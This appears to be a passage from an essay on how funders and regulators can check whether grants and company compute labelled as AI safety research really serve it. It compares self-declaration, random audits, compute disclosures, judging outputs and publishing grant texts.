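**Self-declaration** can take more total time than expert review, which is easy to miss because applicants do the work. If 1,000 applicants each spend five hours on a form, they use 5,000 hours, mostly on proposals that won't be funded. Two experts each spending three hours per grant on 50 randomly chosen grants would use 300. The form is also the easiest of the four methods to game, especially now that a language model can draft the answers.

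Random audits are the best way to measure mislabeling, but they deter it less well. If a funder audits 50 of its 200 grants and the experts catch 80% of the relabeled projects they review, someone with a relabeled project still has an 80% chance of keeping the money. The funder could audit more grants, or bar people it catches from applying again. A ban costs little but would be unfair when experts disagree about what counts as safety research.

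Companies could face similar checks on their computing power. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that they should regularly report how much compute goes to AI development, safety research and customers, and have outside auditors verify the figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But it is easier for an auditor to confirm that a chip was running than to confirm that the job was safety research.

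Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each report describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that group was really used for capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, though a vague description could still hide its purpose. Dean and Larsen warn that companies may misclassify capabilities work without intending to deceive, and think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under pressure to cheat. That might be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capabilities research. But if the 6% is a share of all compute, the error could be as large as Anthropic's entire reported safety share.

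**Judging outputs** is harder to game, since a researcher has to run a safety experiment to publish its results. It works better for grants than for companies, because companies keep most of their capabilities research private, as commenters on *How much of AI labs' research is safety* noted. Even with grants, the papers may arrive two years after the grant is spent, and a funder who punished every unexpected result would discourage exploration. Past papers are more useful for deciding whether to fund someone again.

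Publishing full grant texts takes little work because the texts already exist, and it would let outsiders with different definitions of safety research check the same portfolio. It could also reveal unpublished ideas to competitors or attack methods to criminals, and give future applicants examples to copy. A funder could reduce these problems by waiting a year before publishing and removing dangerous details.

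Combining self-declaration with random audits would fix some of the weaknesses of each. Applicants could state in half a page which experiments address safety and how much staff time those will take. Experts would later compare a random sample of these statements with progress reports and payroll records. Applicants could still plan a token experiment, but they would have to pay someone to run it. An auditor who only wants to estimate the mislabeled share could also promise not to identify individual grants, which would give researchers less reason to tailor their writing to the rubric.
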